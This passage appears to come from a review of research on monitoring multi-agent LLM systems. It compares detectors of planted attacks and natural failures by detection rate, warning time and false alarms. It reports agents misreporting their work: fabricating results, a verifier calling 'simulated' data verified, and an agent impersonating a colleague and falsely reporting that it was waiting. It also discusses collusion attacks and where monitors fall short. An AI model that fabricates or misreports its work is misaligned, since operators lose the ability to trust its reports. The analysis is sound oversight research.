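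Luo and colleagues compared the monitors on the same runs and counted lead time the same way, but they didn't hold the false positive rate constant. They calculated AUROC from complete runs, whereas lead time depends on each monitor's alarm threshold, and they don't report how many healthy runs each monitor flagged at that threshold. A monitor with a looser threshold would warn earlier. They also didn't test a language model that reads the conversation and reasons about it, which is the content filter an operator would be most likely to consider today.

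### How much comes from reading more text

Venkatesh and colleagues did include such filters, which they call judges. One judge receives a single round, others the last five or ten, and one the complete run. The table shows results for attacks in AutoGen. PromptGuard 2 is a classifier that checks individual messages for injected instructions.

| Monitor | Attacks caught at a 5% false positive rate | Alarm within five rounds | AUROC |
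|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 28% | 20% | 0.62 |
| Judge, one round | 41% | 22% | 0.69 |
| Judge, five rounds | 53% | 34% | 0.74 |
| Judge, ten rounds | 61% | 44% | 0.76 |
| Judge, complete run | 71% | not tested | 0.81 |
| G-Safeguard | 62% | 48% | 0.80 |
| GUARDIAN | 63% | 50% | 0.82 |
| BlindGuard | 65% | 52% | 0.82 |
| CASPIAN | 87% | 79% | 0.94 |

A judge that read the complete run caught 30 percentage points more attacks than one that read a single round, and CASPIAN caught 16 points more than the complete-run judge. About two thirds of CASPIAN's advantage over the single-round judge therefore came from reading the complete run, without any model of which agents influence which others. The complete-run judge also caught more attacks than any of the three graph-based detectors.

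The remaining 16 points may not come from modelling interaction either, because CASPIAN has access to memory, tools and execution data as well as messages. With messages alone, its detection rate across all settings fell from 79% to 61%. The complete-run judge caught 71% in AutoGen and 69% in LLM Debate. These averages cover different frameworks, so the comparison is rough, but it provides no evidence that modelling influence works better than reading the messages when both monitors have only the messages.

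Venkatesh and colleagues write that offline monitors received the full execution record, but they don't publish the judges' prompts, so it's unclear what data the judge received. If the judge received tool results and memory as well as messages, CASPIAN's 16-point advantage is a reasonable estimate of what its method adds. If the judge received only messages, the advantage could be entirely due to CASPIAN's extra data.

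The early-warning comparison also leaves out the content filter that CASPIAN most needed to beat. Venkatesh and colleagues ran the complete-run judge only after a run had ended, but an operator could give it the run so far after every round. They argue that wider windows make a judge slower to notice fast attacks, but in their results the judge caught more attacks within five rounds with each wider window.

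The advantage is also less certain outside AutoGen. In the main comparison for LLM Debate, CASPIAN catches 84% of attacks and the complete-run judge catches 69%. But when Venkatesh and colleagues split CASPIAN's results in the same framework by benchmark and type of attack, all six values lie between 72% and 76%, so they cannot average 84%. Their average weighted by number of scenarios is 74%, which would reduce CASPIAN's lead over the judge from 16 points to about five. The same calculation for AutoGen gives 86%, close to the reported 87%.

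### What counts as a success, and against whom

Venkatesh and colleagues count every attacked run as bad, even if the attack failed. *MAS-Guard* (2026), which presents a newer guardrail for groups of agents, reports that only 27–31% of attacks succeeded without a guardrail. Its tests include TAMAS and ACIArena, the two benchmarks behind the CASPIAN results, along with several others. If most attacks in the CASPIAN runs also failed, a monitor that reacted only to actual spread would have scored badly, and a high score would mainly show that a monitor notices attacks.

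The choice of attacks also puts some content filters at a disadvantage. In 150 of the 558 attack scenarios, agents collude, contradict each other or behave unreliably. A filter that looks for injected instructions, such as PromptGuard 2, may have nothing to detect in these runs, which partly explains its low score. Venkatesh and colleagues don't explain how they tuned any of the competing monitors.

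By late 2026, the guardrails in this comparison were no longer current. *MAS-Guard* reports a lower attack success rate than every other method in its tests. But it measures how many attacks the guardrail stops, so its results can't be added directly to the table for CASPIAN.

A newer judge wouldn't necessarily do much better. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked language models to find the decisive mistake in 126 failed multi-agent runs. GPT-5.5 chose the right step in 45% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did so in 45–50% across repeated tests. A newer judge might improve more at deciding whether a run is failing, since that is a different task from finding the mistake in a run known to have failed.

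### The same text, with and without a network

Some experiments better isolate the value of the network by giving several detectors the same text. *GRAD* (2026) gives three detectors of attacks on agents the same excerpts, cut to 200 characters per step. A text-only detector reached an AUROC of 0.864, one that also used the order of the steps reached 0.917, and the paper's own graph-based method reached 0.970. About half the gain over text alone therefore came from order. The short excerpts may also have hurt the text-only detector most, because it had no other input. A detector that used only the length of the run still scored 0.777.

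*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) found almost no benefit from the graph. A simple neural network that didn't use the graph nearly matched the best graph neural network, and in the main test, decision-tree methods that used the same text embeddings beat both. Most of the signal came from the content of the tool calls. The two papers study different attacks, so how much the graph helps may depend on the attack.

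The developers of SCCAL and CASPIAN had no part in the next two comparisons. The first, *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), tested 25 detectors on agents that solve escape-room puzzles together. One agent picks out the real clue among false ones, another solves the maths or coding problem in that clue, and a third uses the result to adjust an instrument. In harder rooms, a fourth agent plans the order of the puzzles. The program that generates the puzzles supplies the correct result of every step, so no human or language model has to decide which actions were wrong. About 20% of the 17,180 actions were wrong, even though no attacks were planted.

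| Detector | What it uses | Examples of mistakes it learned from | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Text embeddings, response times and token counts | Many | 0.88 |
| G-Safeguard | Text and network | Many | 0.83 |
| DOMINANT | Text and network | None | 0.70 |
| Gemma 4 judges | Text | None or three | 0.54–0.63 |
| BlindGuard | Text and network | None | 0.42 |

BlindGuard did worse than guessing in one test, but had an AUROC of 0.82 on the attacks in AutoGen. The tests covered different kinds of failure and were also scored differently, since Ma and colleagues scored individual actions and Venkatesh and colleagues scored whole runs. The kind of failure may still help explain the gap, because BlindGuard learns to find agents that stand out from their group, and an agent that makes an accidental arithmetic mistake may not stand out.

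The best detector, XGBoost, is a standard decision-tree method that doesn't use the network. Labelled examples of mistakes improved detection much more than designing detectors for multi-agent systems did, although Ma and colleagues conclude that such design matters. The benefit of labelled examples may be overstated, because they divided the actions at random between training and testing, so actions from the same run could end up in both. XGBoost's input includes everything the agents had written earlier in the run, which might have let it match a test action to a run that had a mistake in the training data.

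The judges' poor results say little about strong content filters, because all of them were open models with at most 31 billion parameters.

Zhao and colleagues also adapted two of the graph-based detectors and ran them on recorded software repairs. G-Safeguard's AUROC was 0.824, compared with 0.819 for a linear model that used hand-picked features of each run. GUARDIAN's was 0.767, compared with 0.765 for a ready-made outlier detector that used only the run's size and event counts. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The runs were not produced by teams of agents, and the adaptations left out parts of the original methods, so the results don't refute the published ones. But they show that a complicated graph-based detector can fail to beat simple counts, a baseline that neither the SCCAL nor the CASPIAN comparison includes.

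### Structure first, then content

Combining both kinds of evidence may work better than using either alone. In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, George, Ray and colleagues (2025) at IBM Research looked for bad loops, in which agents repeat work without making progress. Their test system uses a supervising agent, a search agent and a stock agent to answer questions about the stock market. Of its 1,575 recorded runs, 57 contained a bad loop.

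George and colleagues report F1 scores. If precision, *P*, is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, *R*, is the share of bad runs that the monitor catches, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A monitor that flagged every run here would have a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.036, so its F1 would be 0.07.

| Method | Bad loops caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
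|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often one step calls another | 25 | 525 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Find repeated sequences of steps | 50 | about 115 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Compare the content of outputs | 52 | 267 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Find repeated sequences, then compare content | 49 | about 30 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

The better of the paper's two structural methods scored 0.45, well above the 0.28 for content similarity alone. The abstract gives the weaker method's 0.08 as the score for structure alone, which makes structure look almost worthless.

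The two checks work well in sequence because they make different mistakes. A check for repeated steps can wrongly flag an agent that looks up three companies, but comparing the outputs can show that each step produced something new. A content similarity check can wrongly flag price histories of different companies, because a text encoder rates them as similar even when the numbers differ substantially. Running the similarity check only on runs that contained repeated sequences eliminated about 85 false alarms and lost roughly one real loop.

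This is evidence about wasted work in one application, not about cascades. George and colleagues also chose the best thresholds on the same runs they report, so the scores are somewhat optimistic. They automatically labelled some runs as bad for reaching a limit on repeated steps, which gave a structural method an advantage on those runs.

### When almost every run is healthy

Bad loops occurred in 3.6% of the IBM runs, and cascades may be much rarer than that. Suppose that one run in 1,000 cascades, and that a monitor catches 87% of cascades with a 5% false positive rate, as CASPIAN did with attacks in AutoGen. In 100,000 runs, there are 100 cascades and 99,900 healthy runs. The monitor catches 87 cascades and raises 4,995 false alarms, so the share of its alarms that are correct is

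87 / (87 + 4,995) ≈ 1.7%.

An operator would have to investigate about 58 alarms to find one cascade. With the complete-run judge, which caught 71% of cascades, 1.4% of alarms would be real, or about one in 70. The two monitors differ greatly in the table for CASPIAN, but this operator would hardly notice the difference.

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching additional cascades. If a monitor caught only half the cascades but flagged just one healthy run in 1,000, a third of its alarms would be correct. None of the comparisons reports detection at such a low false positive rate, and the CASPIAN test, with 169 healthy runs per framework, had too few to measure it. Even if a monitor flagged none of the 169, its true false positive rate could be as high as 1.8%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 healthy runs without an alarm.

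Running two monitors in sequence could also help here. If the complete-run judge reviewed every CASPIAN alarm and the two monitors' errors were independent, the pair would catch about 62% of cascades and flag 0.25% of healthy runs. About one in five of the remaining alarms would be correct. This estimate is optimistic because a healthy run that triggers one monitor by looking unusual is more likely to trigger the other.

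### Access, cost, privacy, explanation and calibration

The monitors also differ in what an operator must provide. PromptGuard 2 needs one message at a time, and a judge needs the text of the run so far. CASPIAN needs logs from all four channels and a map of which agents can reach each other. Venkatesh and colleagues acknowledge that if some channels' logs are missing, its performance could fall to about the level they measured without those channels. SCCAL needs only messages in a live run, but Luo and colleagues collected about 2,000 healthy runs to train and test it. A company that has just set up its agents won't have that many healthy runs.

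Interaction monitors add less delay than language-model judges, but the difference can be small relative to the length of a round. CASPIAN added 84–287 milliseconds to rounds that took 13–30 seconds. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports 556–734 milliseconds for a language-model judge that checks a single agent's actions, compared with 32 milliseconds for its own small neural network. That judge would lengthen the same 13–30 second rounds by only 2–6%, though a judge that reads a long multi-agent run would take longer.

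Most of the expense comes from the amount of text processed. If each of 20 rounds produces 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), a filter that reads each message once processes 20,000 tokens, while a language-model judge that rereads the whole conversation after every round processes 210,000. Ma and colleagues found that their judges cost about 100 times as much to run as conventional detectors. An operator could avoid most of that cost by using a judge only to review alarms from a cheaper monitor.

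The two kinds of monitor differ less in privacy than their descriptions suggest. CASPIAN's influence matrix contains no text, but calculating it requires processing messages, memory and tool results, and SCCAL has to turn every message into an embedding. Both can do this on the operator's own computers and delete the text afterwards. A judge can also run locally, but an operator who wants the strongest models usually has to send the conversations to another company. The structural methods from IBM need only the names and order of the steps, so they offer more privacy than any monitor that reads content. Venkatesh and colleagues didn't test CASPIAN on execution data alone, so their results don't show how well it works without text.

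A judge can explain an alarm, for example by pointing out that the payment agent treated a colleague's confirmation as a manager's approval. CASPIAN can identify the agents that seem to have started and spread the problem, but someone still has to read their messages to find out what the problem was. Zhao and colleagues found that language models were clearly better than structural methods at locating the decisive step in a failed run. GPT-5.5 was correct 45% of the time, compared with 21% for the best structural method and 12% for random guessing. Because it was still wrong more than half the time, its explanations need checking too.

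An operator needs healthy runs to measure any monitor's false positive rate. Venkatesh and colleagues present CASPIAN as working without them, which is true of its live alarm rule. But for the result of 87% at a 5% false positive rate, they set the threshold using the 169 healthy runs in the test itself. Five percent of 169 is only about eight runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 9%.

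A fixed threshold can also produce a different false positive rate when the runs change. *GRAD*'s detector was set to flag 5% of healthy runs during development, but it flagged 7.5% of healthy runs in the test, and the text-only detector flagged 9.2%. Changing the language model behind the agents can have a larger effect. CASPIAN's AUROC in AutoGen fell from 0.94 with GPT-5.4 to 0.86 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Judges can be even more sensitive. The AUROC of the largest judge Ma and colleagues tested varied by almost 0.38 depending on the agents' model. An operator who upgrades the agents should therefore measure the monitor's false positive rate again before relying on its alarms.

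## Recorded runs: when faults enter, and whether a monitor can warn midway

Most of the monitors discussed so far were tested on failures that experimenters had planted. In recorded runs, agents also go wrong on their own, and a researcher can trace a failure back to the step where it began. The time between that step and the failure is roughly how long a monitor would have had to give a warning.

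Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, did this for 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Most of the runs come from Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed attempts by Magentic-One and CaptainAgent to answer research questions. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. In CaptainAgent, a manager assembles a small team of expert agents for each question.

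### Tracing a failure back to its origin

The researchers had a fresh instance of Claude, Anthropic's language model, read each run in full and fill in a form with 38 fields. The central field records the origin, the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. Other fields record what kind of fault it was, where agents reused it, whether anything in the run contradicted it, whether anyone flagged it, and what happened next. No human has yet checked a sample of the forms.

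Human labels provide a partial check on Claude's. People had already marked the decisive step in every Who&When run, meaning the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. The step Claude marked as the fault's origin was the same one in 45% of runs and within one step of it in 59%. Claude's step was earlier in 37 of 88 runs, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that an agent later acted on. The two labels are defined differently, so they needn't match, but a monitor that perfectly reproduced one would match the other in less than half of the runs.

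Wrong decisions made with adequate information caused 42% of the failures, and fabricated facts or results caused 26%. Another 11% began when an agent misread or dropped something it had observed, as the forecasting agent did with the sales chart. Failure typically came 8.5 steps after these observation errors, compared with five steps after fabrications, although there were only ten observation errors.

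Claude recorded a cascade in 23 of the 95 runs, while agents kept the error and reused it in 74. The two categories overlap, but a monitor that raises an alert only after an error has spread widely might miss many ordinary failures.

### How much time a warning would have

In the Who&When runs, the median fault entered 18% of the way through. The failure came a median of 5.5 steps later, or about two thirds of the run's length. The two systems differed considerably.

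| System | Runs | Median steps from fault to failure | Runs with evidence against the error | Runs in which someone or something flagged a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 29 | 18 | 90% | 41% |
| CaptainAgent | 59 | 5 | 64% | 25% |

So there is usually time to warn after a fault, but very little before it. In a typical CaptainAgent run of nine steps, 18% is less than two steps, and in a typical Magentic-One run of 33 steps, it is about six. A monitor that compares a run with its own earlier behaviour, as CASPIAN does, would have almost no healthy behaviour to use as a baseline. Critical slowing down would be even harder to detect, because measuring it takes dozens of rounds.

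The runs often already contained the evidence needed to stop the error. In 68 runs (72%), an observation or message contradicted the error before the failure, and in 32 of these the evidence was present when the fault entered. Agents acted on it in only seven runs. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on, like the verifier that noted some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms in question as verified.

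A content filter that compared each claim with the rest of the run might therefore have flagged the fault as it occurred in about a third of the failures. Claude similarly estimated that an independent judge reading the unused evidence would have addressed 74% of the failures, and a better coordination protocol 19%. But nobody reran the agents with these controls in place. The study also contains no successful runs, so we can't tell from it how often successful teams also ignore contrary evidence. If they do so regularly, a filter that flagged every instance would raise many false alarms.

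An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but an agent other than the one at fault or its orchestrator did so in only three of them. None of the responses fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the trouble, and soon got stuck again.

That result is partly built into the method, though, because the form records a fault that led to the final failure, so an error that agents fully repaired would normally not be recorded. In 11 runs, Claude placed the origin after the step that people had marked as decisive. In most of these, the agents had repaired the earlier error and then failed because of another one. Agents do sometimes recover, but we can't estimate how often from failed runs alone.

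The researchers also found a problem with Who&When. In 26 of its 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a call from the orchestrator and ended the work. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of these failures. This problem affects two of the monitors below, which are tested on Who&When.

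### What the MAST taxonomy adds

The best-known earlier account of these failures is MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) presented in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They studied 150 runs closely and identified 14 failure modes in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification of the result. Human annotators applied the categories consistently, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Their dataset has more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven frameworks.

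MAST describes what went wrong, not when it began. Wang, Wen and colleagues assigned the mode "incorrect verification" to 44 of their runs. Sixteen of these began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, six with a garbled handoff, four with a misread observation, and two with a defective task description. A monitor triggered only by the verifier's failure would miss the early part of all 44.

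Other modes are visible while agents are still working. For example, agents needlessly repeated steps in 33 of the 95 runs, which a program can detect without understanding the task. But this sign may not apply to every kind of team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST came from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of its modes, including repeated steps, depend on this shared process and don't arise in the same form when each agent keeps its own context.

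Most research on diagnosing failures has analyzed runs after they ended. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 studies of failure diagnosis, all of which required a finished run. A monitor that must warn midway has only the part of the run recorded so far, and whether the run will fail is still unknown.

### AgentForesight: continue or raise an alarm

In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to monitor runs in progress. After every step, the model reads the run so far and either lets the agents continue or raises an alarm, identifying the decisive error and the agent responsible.

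The training and test data consist of about 2,300 runs on maths, coding and more open-ended tasks that require tools. Some of the failures occurred naturally, and for these, several judge models had to agree on the decisive step. For the others, the researchers inserted an error into a successful run, let the agents continue, and kept the altered run only if it failed.

The model was trained in two stages. The first used pairs of prefixes that differed by a single step. The right answer was to continue for the prefix that stopped just before the decisive error, and to raise an alarm for the one that included it. The second stage rewarded the model for naming the right agent and for naming a step close to the decisive error, with a higher reward the closer it was.

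On runs held back for testing, the resulting model, with 7 billion parameters, clearly outperformed much larger ones that had no such training.

| Measure | AgentForesight | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for naming the exact step | 66.4% | 46.6% |
| Average distance from the decisive error | 0.59 steps | 1.77 steps |
| Healthy runs with a false alarm | 2.4% | 43.2% |

The model's F1 was 48.7% on open-ended tasks, much lower than on maths (77.4%) or coding (78.9%). Business agents' tasks are probably more like the open-ended ones.

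The average distance of 0.59 steps is the gap between the step where the model places the error and the step where it occurred, so it doesn't measure how quickly the model raised the alarm. If the model raises an alarm at step 9 and correctly places the error at step 3, the distance is zero. The average also leaves out failed runs in which the model raised no alarm.

The reported false alarm rate may also be too low. Zhang and colleagues removed successful runs that contained an invalid tool call or a turn that strayed from its goal, to keep the model from learning that such steps were safe. Ordinary successful runs contain small mistakes that agents later fix, and a monitor might well flag those.

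On Who&When, which was not used in training, AgentForesight identified the right step 57.7% of the time, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1, and was off by 1.62 steps on average. But the scores appear to have different denominators, since they match 15 correct steps out of 26 for AgentForesight, 16 out of 42 for GPT-4.1, and 16 out of 43 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each model's score probably covers only the runs in which it raised an alarm. If all three models were tested on the same 43 runs, AgentForesight raised no alarm in 17 of them and identified the right step in 35% of the total, slightly less than the other two. Who&When contains only failures, so it can't provide an outside check on false alarms.

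### PrefixGuard: learning from outcomes alone

Marking the decisive error in thousands of runs takes a lot of work. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids that work by training only on whether each run eventually succeeded.

PrefixGuard turns each step into a record with fields such as the action, the tool, its result and its status. It represents the record by its word frequencies, with more weight on distinctive words. A small neural network sorts the step into one of 16 or 32 event types, which it learns during training to help predict failure and which have no predefined meaning. A second network processes the events in order, updates its memory after each one, and estimates the probability that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps. PrefixGuard raises an alarm when this estimate first reaches a threshold.

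Huang and colleagues tested PrefixGuard on four benchmarks in which agents use websites, command lines or customer-service tools. They set the alarm threshold aiming to flag about 10% of successful runs. Averaged over different prediction horizons, PrefixGuard caught 56–93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. Its first alarm came with 15–39% of the run remaining, compared with 3–12% for older methods of analysing logs. In a 20-step run, that gives roughly three to eight steps of warning instead of one or two. In one example, an agent was trying to restore picture messaging on a phone. The alarm came in step 13 of 20, while the agent was repeating repairs without changing the network mode.

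PrefixGuard's advantage seems to come mainly from the content of the records. A version without memory for the order of steps did slightly better on two benchmarks and slightly worse on the other two. Skipping the event types and using word frequencies directly improved predictions a little on all four. The event types still help explain an alarm, because with them the run can be drawn as a path through a small diagram of states.

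The benchmarks mostly involve one agent and its tools, so they don't show how PrefixGuard would handle messages among several agents. Huang and colleagues also didn't measure its performance on unseen tasks or agents. Scores pooled over many tasks can partly reflect task difficulty, and *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines this problem. A newer monitor, *Dream2Discern* (2026), addresses the multi-agent case and, after each step, predicts the final outcome.

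Another drawback of training on outcomes is that every step of a failed run can count as a sign of failure, even the sound steps before the fault. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) instead changes the labels at the first critical error that the agent doesn't correct.

Task failure is also a poor proxy for rule violations. Huang and colleagues checked 359 customer-service runs against five rules, such as a limit on where refunds may go. Nineteen of the 94 failed runs broke at least one rule, as did 21 of the 265 successful ones. A monitor trained on task outcomes would therefore learn to treat more than half of the runs with violations as healthy.

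Watching an agent's confidence requires no training, but *Last Step Matters* (2026) found it of limited use for early prediction on long research tasks. In correct runs, confidence at the final step was 15 percentage points above its average over the first 70% of the run, and in incorrect runs it was 6 points below. Much of the difference thus appeared only at the end, when a warning is least useful.

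### Transitions in good and failed runs

ProMAS (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) tries to predict the next error, whereas AgentForesight looks for one that has already happened. ProMAS first measures how each step changes the meaning of the conversation by taking the difference between the conversation's embeddings before and after the step. It then groups these differences into 30 types.

The next stage uses a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next event depends only on the current one. ProMAS counts how often type *j* follows type *i* in failed runs (*F*) and in successful runs (*S*), and estimates the risk of the transition as

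λᵢⱼ = (Fᵢⱼ + ε) / (Fᵢⱼ + Sᵢⱼ + β),

where *ε* and *β* are constants that prevent extreme values for rare transitions. Suppose *ε* is 1 and *β* is 2. A transition that occurred 12 times in failed runs and three times in successful ones has a risk of 13/17, or about 0.76. With the counts reversed, the risk is 4/17, or about 0.24.

During a run, another network predicts which types of step are likely to come next, and ProMAS averages the risks of the five most likely transitions. It raises an alarm if this average jumps by more than 0.15 in one step or rises far above its usual level. The alarm can therefore come before an agent writes the faulty message.

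Zhao, Liu and colleagues don't list which transitions are more common in failed runs, so an operator can't learn from their results what a dangerous sequence looks like. It's also unclear where the counts for successful runs come from, because the only dataset they describe is Who&When. They may have counted the steps before the first error as successful. If so, ProMAS compares early and late parts of failed runs, and some differences may only reflect how far the work has progressed.

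ProMAS's alarms came early but were usually wrong. On average, ProMAS had read 26.8% of the run when it raised an alarm, and it identified the exact faulty step in 23.0% of runs. Random guessing achieved 14.4%. MASC, a monitor that checks each action after it happens, achieved 21.6% after reading 42.2% of the run. ProMAS's lead over MASC amounts to two of the 148 test runs. Even that lead may be an error. The paper gives ProMAS's accuracy on the Magentic-One runs as 19.1% in one place and 14.9% in another, and the lower figure would make the two monitors equal.

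Random guessing is also a weak baseline. Since faults tend to enter early, a monitor that always named the second or third step might do better than chance without reading the run.

### Cheap warnings, and a pilot that acted on them

Some warning signs can be detected without a trained model. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that monitored a team with an orchestrator, a search agent and an agent that ran code. The program raised a warning when the team repeated an action, alternated between the same two actions, stopped finding new information, or had several tool errors in a row.

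Repetition can be easy to spot. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A simple counter of these reports could have ended the wait much earlier.

These warnings are closer to interaction monitoring than the trained monitors are, but most of the methods mix the two approaches.

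| Method | What it reads | What it judges | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight | The text so far, with each agent's role | Whether a step is a decisive error | Content |
| PrefixGuard | Words, tool results and status codes, in order | Whether the steps resemble those of failing runs | Mostly content |
| ProMAS | Changes in meaning from step to step | Whether the sequence is typical of failure | Between the two |
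| Warnings of Li and colleagues | Repeated actions, new information, tool errors, budget | Whether the work is still advancing | Closer to interaction |

Unlike CASPIAN, none of the four estimates which agents influence which others. They show that a run can contain early signs of failure, but they don't test whether influence between agents is one of those signs.

Li and colleagues ran their team on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. In 67 runs, the team failed or stopped without a usable answer, and 56 of these had triggered a warning. In those 56 runs, the team used an average of 58% of its tokens after the first warning. The average was 55% for the easiest questions, 64% for the middle level, and 47% for the hardest.

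This leaves a lot of computation to save, but only if the warnings are reliable. In total, 83 runs triggered a warning, so 27 of the 98 runs with a usable answer must have been among them, a false positive rate of about 28%. An operator who stopped every run at its first warning would have lost those 27 answers. Some of them may have been wrong, because "usable" only means that the orchestrator accepted the answer. When Li and colleagues had a model grade 30 usable answers, it marked only 12 as correct.

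They then tried acting on the warnings in a pilot with ten middle-level questions. After a loop warning, the team had to vary its search, and after a warning about missing evidence, it had to open a source. The team produced eight usable answers. Failed runs used 30% of their tokens after the first warning, compared with 64% in the main experiment.

The second result comes from a single run, because only one of the pilot's two failures triggered a warning. A later warning would also lower the share without saving any tokens. The eight usable answers are also weak evidence, because 62% of middle-level runs in the main experiment produced one, and at that rate ten runs would yield at least eight about one time in five. Reliably distinguishing a true rate of 80% from 62% would take about 100 questions with the policy and 100 without it.

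Li and colleagues call the comparison directional, which is fair. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* gives the general idea some support. It reports that FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that restarts unpromising runs, reduced token use by 14.6–20.4% at a false positive rate of 5%.

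## Tests of what failure predictors measure

Studies of failure prediction usually compute AUROC over runs on many different tasks. Runs fail much more often on some tasks than on others, so a predictor can get a high AUROC by recognising the hard tasks, without reading the run's steps. Using run length can also raise AUROC, because failed runs are often longer. Neither method would help an operator tell whether the run in progress is going wrong.

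### A score of 0.9 without reading the run

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, by EsfandyariDoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), illustrates the problem with two programming tasks. The same agent attempted each task ten times, failing the easy task once and the hard task nine times. Suppose a predictor gives every run of the easy task a risk of 0.1 and every run of the hard task 0.9.

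Ten failed and ten successful runs make 100 pairs for AUROC to compare, and a tie counts as half a point.

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | 81 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | 0 |

The predictor gets 90 of 100 points, so its AUROC pooled over all runs is 0.9. Within each task, every comparison is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The predictor separates the hard task from the easy one but doesn't identify which runs within each task will fail.

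In general,

pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC between tasks),

where *w* is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task. Here *w* is 0.18, but it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. In the main collections of runs that EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues studied, it was at most 0.07%. A monitor could go from guessing to perfection at telling runs of the same task apart, and those pairs would raise its pooled score by less than 0.0004.

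Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out that if a benchmark has only one run per task, *w* is zero and a pooled score can't by itself show that a predictor detects anything about the individual run. Bulut closely reconstructed a published predictor that reads a language model's internal activations after four tokens of reasoning. The reconstruction scored 0.849 across problems and 0.496 within them.

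Tasks with extreme failure rates are common. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks. It solved 77 of them every time and 28 never, so for 70% of the tasks, the task alone predicted the outcome. The concern applies more to PrefixGuard, which learns from outcomes pooled over many tasks, than to the training of AgentForesight, which used pairs of prefixes that differ by one step.

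### What remains when the task is fixed

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues collected about 164,000 recorded runs in which agents attempted the same tasks repeatedly. Most were coding tasks, but one collection covers ten domains and 17 models. For the stricter test, they compared a failed run with a successful one only if both came from the same model attempting the same task. Depending on the collection, 22–41% of model-task combinations included both outcomes and could be used. The runs come from single agents with tools, so the study tests failure prediction in general, not the monitoring of teams of agents.

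Some of the predictors used only the task's text or the results of other attempts, with no data from the current run. Others used features of the steps so far, such as message length, errors, repetition and the variety of tools. The researchers also tested three monitors from earlier work, including EarlyEval, which is meant to predict failures early.

| Predictor | Model behind the agent | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within tasks |
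|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of other attempts | Llama 3 | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Steps so far, after 2 turns | Llama 3 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Steps so far, after 5 turns | Llama 3 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Steps so far, after 10 turns | Llama 3 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| Steps so far, after 20 turns | Llama 3 | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| EarlyEval, before the agent acts | Qwen3-Coder | up to 0.72 | 0.500 |
| EarlyEval, at the end of the run | Qwen3-Coder | up to 0.77 | below 0.58 |

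The predictor with the best pooled score uses no data from the run. EarlyEval reached most of its final pooled score before the agent acted. On the same Qwen3-Coder runs, the researchers' own predictor had a within-task score of 0.49 to 0.50 for the first twenty turns, although its pooled score was about 0.66.

In the collection with 17 models, predicting failure from the results of other attempts gave a pooled AUROC of 0.894, and using the current run alone gave 0.726. Using both gave 0.923, so reading the whole run added only 0.029. The problem also occurs outside coding. On tau2-bench, a benchmark of tool-using agents in fields such as retail and telecoms, failure rates alone would allow a pooled AUROC of 0.94–0.98.

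### Signals about the run itself come late

In the table, the AUROC within tasks rises with the number of turns. Some of this rise could come from short runs dropping out, since the figure after two turns covers about 80,000 runs and the figure after 20 turns covers only 36,000. The researchers therefore followed a fixed group of about 64,000 runs that all lasted at least ten turns. In this group, the AUROC within tasks still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the signal does grow as a run develops.

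Across the 17 models, the AUROC within tasks also fell as capability rose (correlation −0.66), from 0.832 for the weakest model to 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models differ in more than capability, so this is only an association, but it is a reason to retest a monitor when the agents improve.

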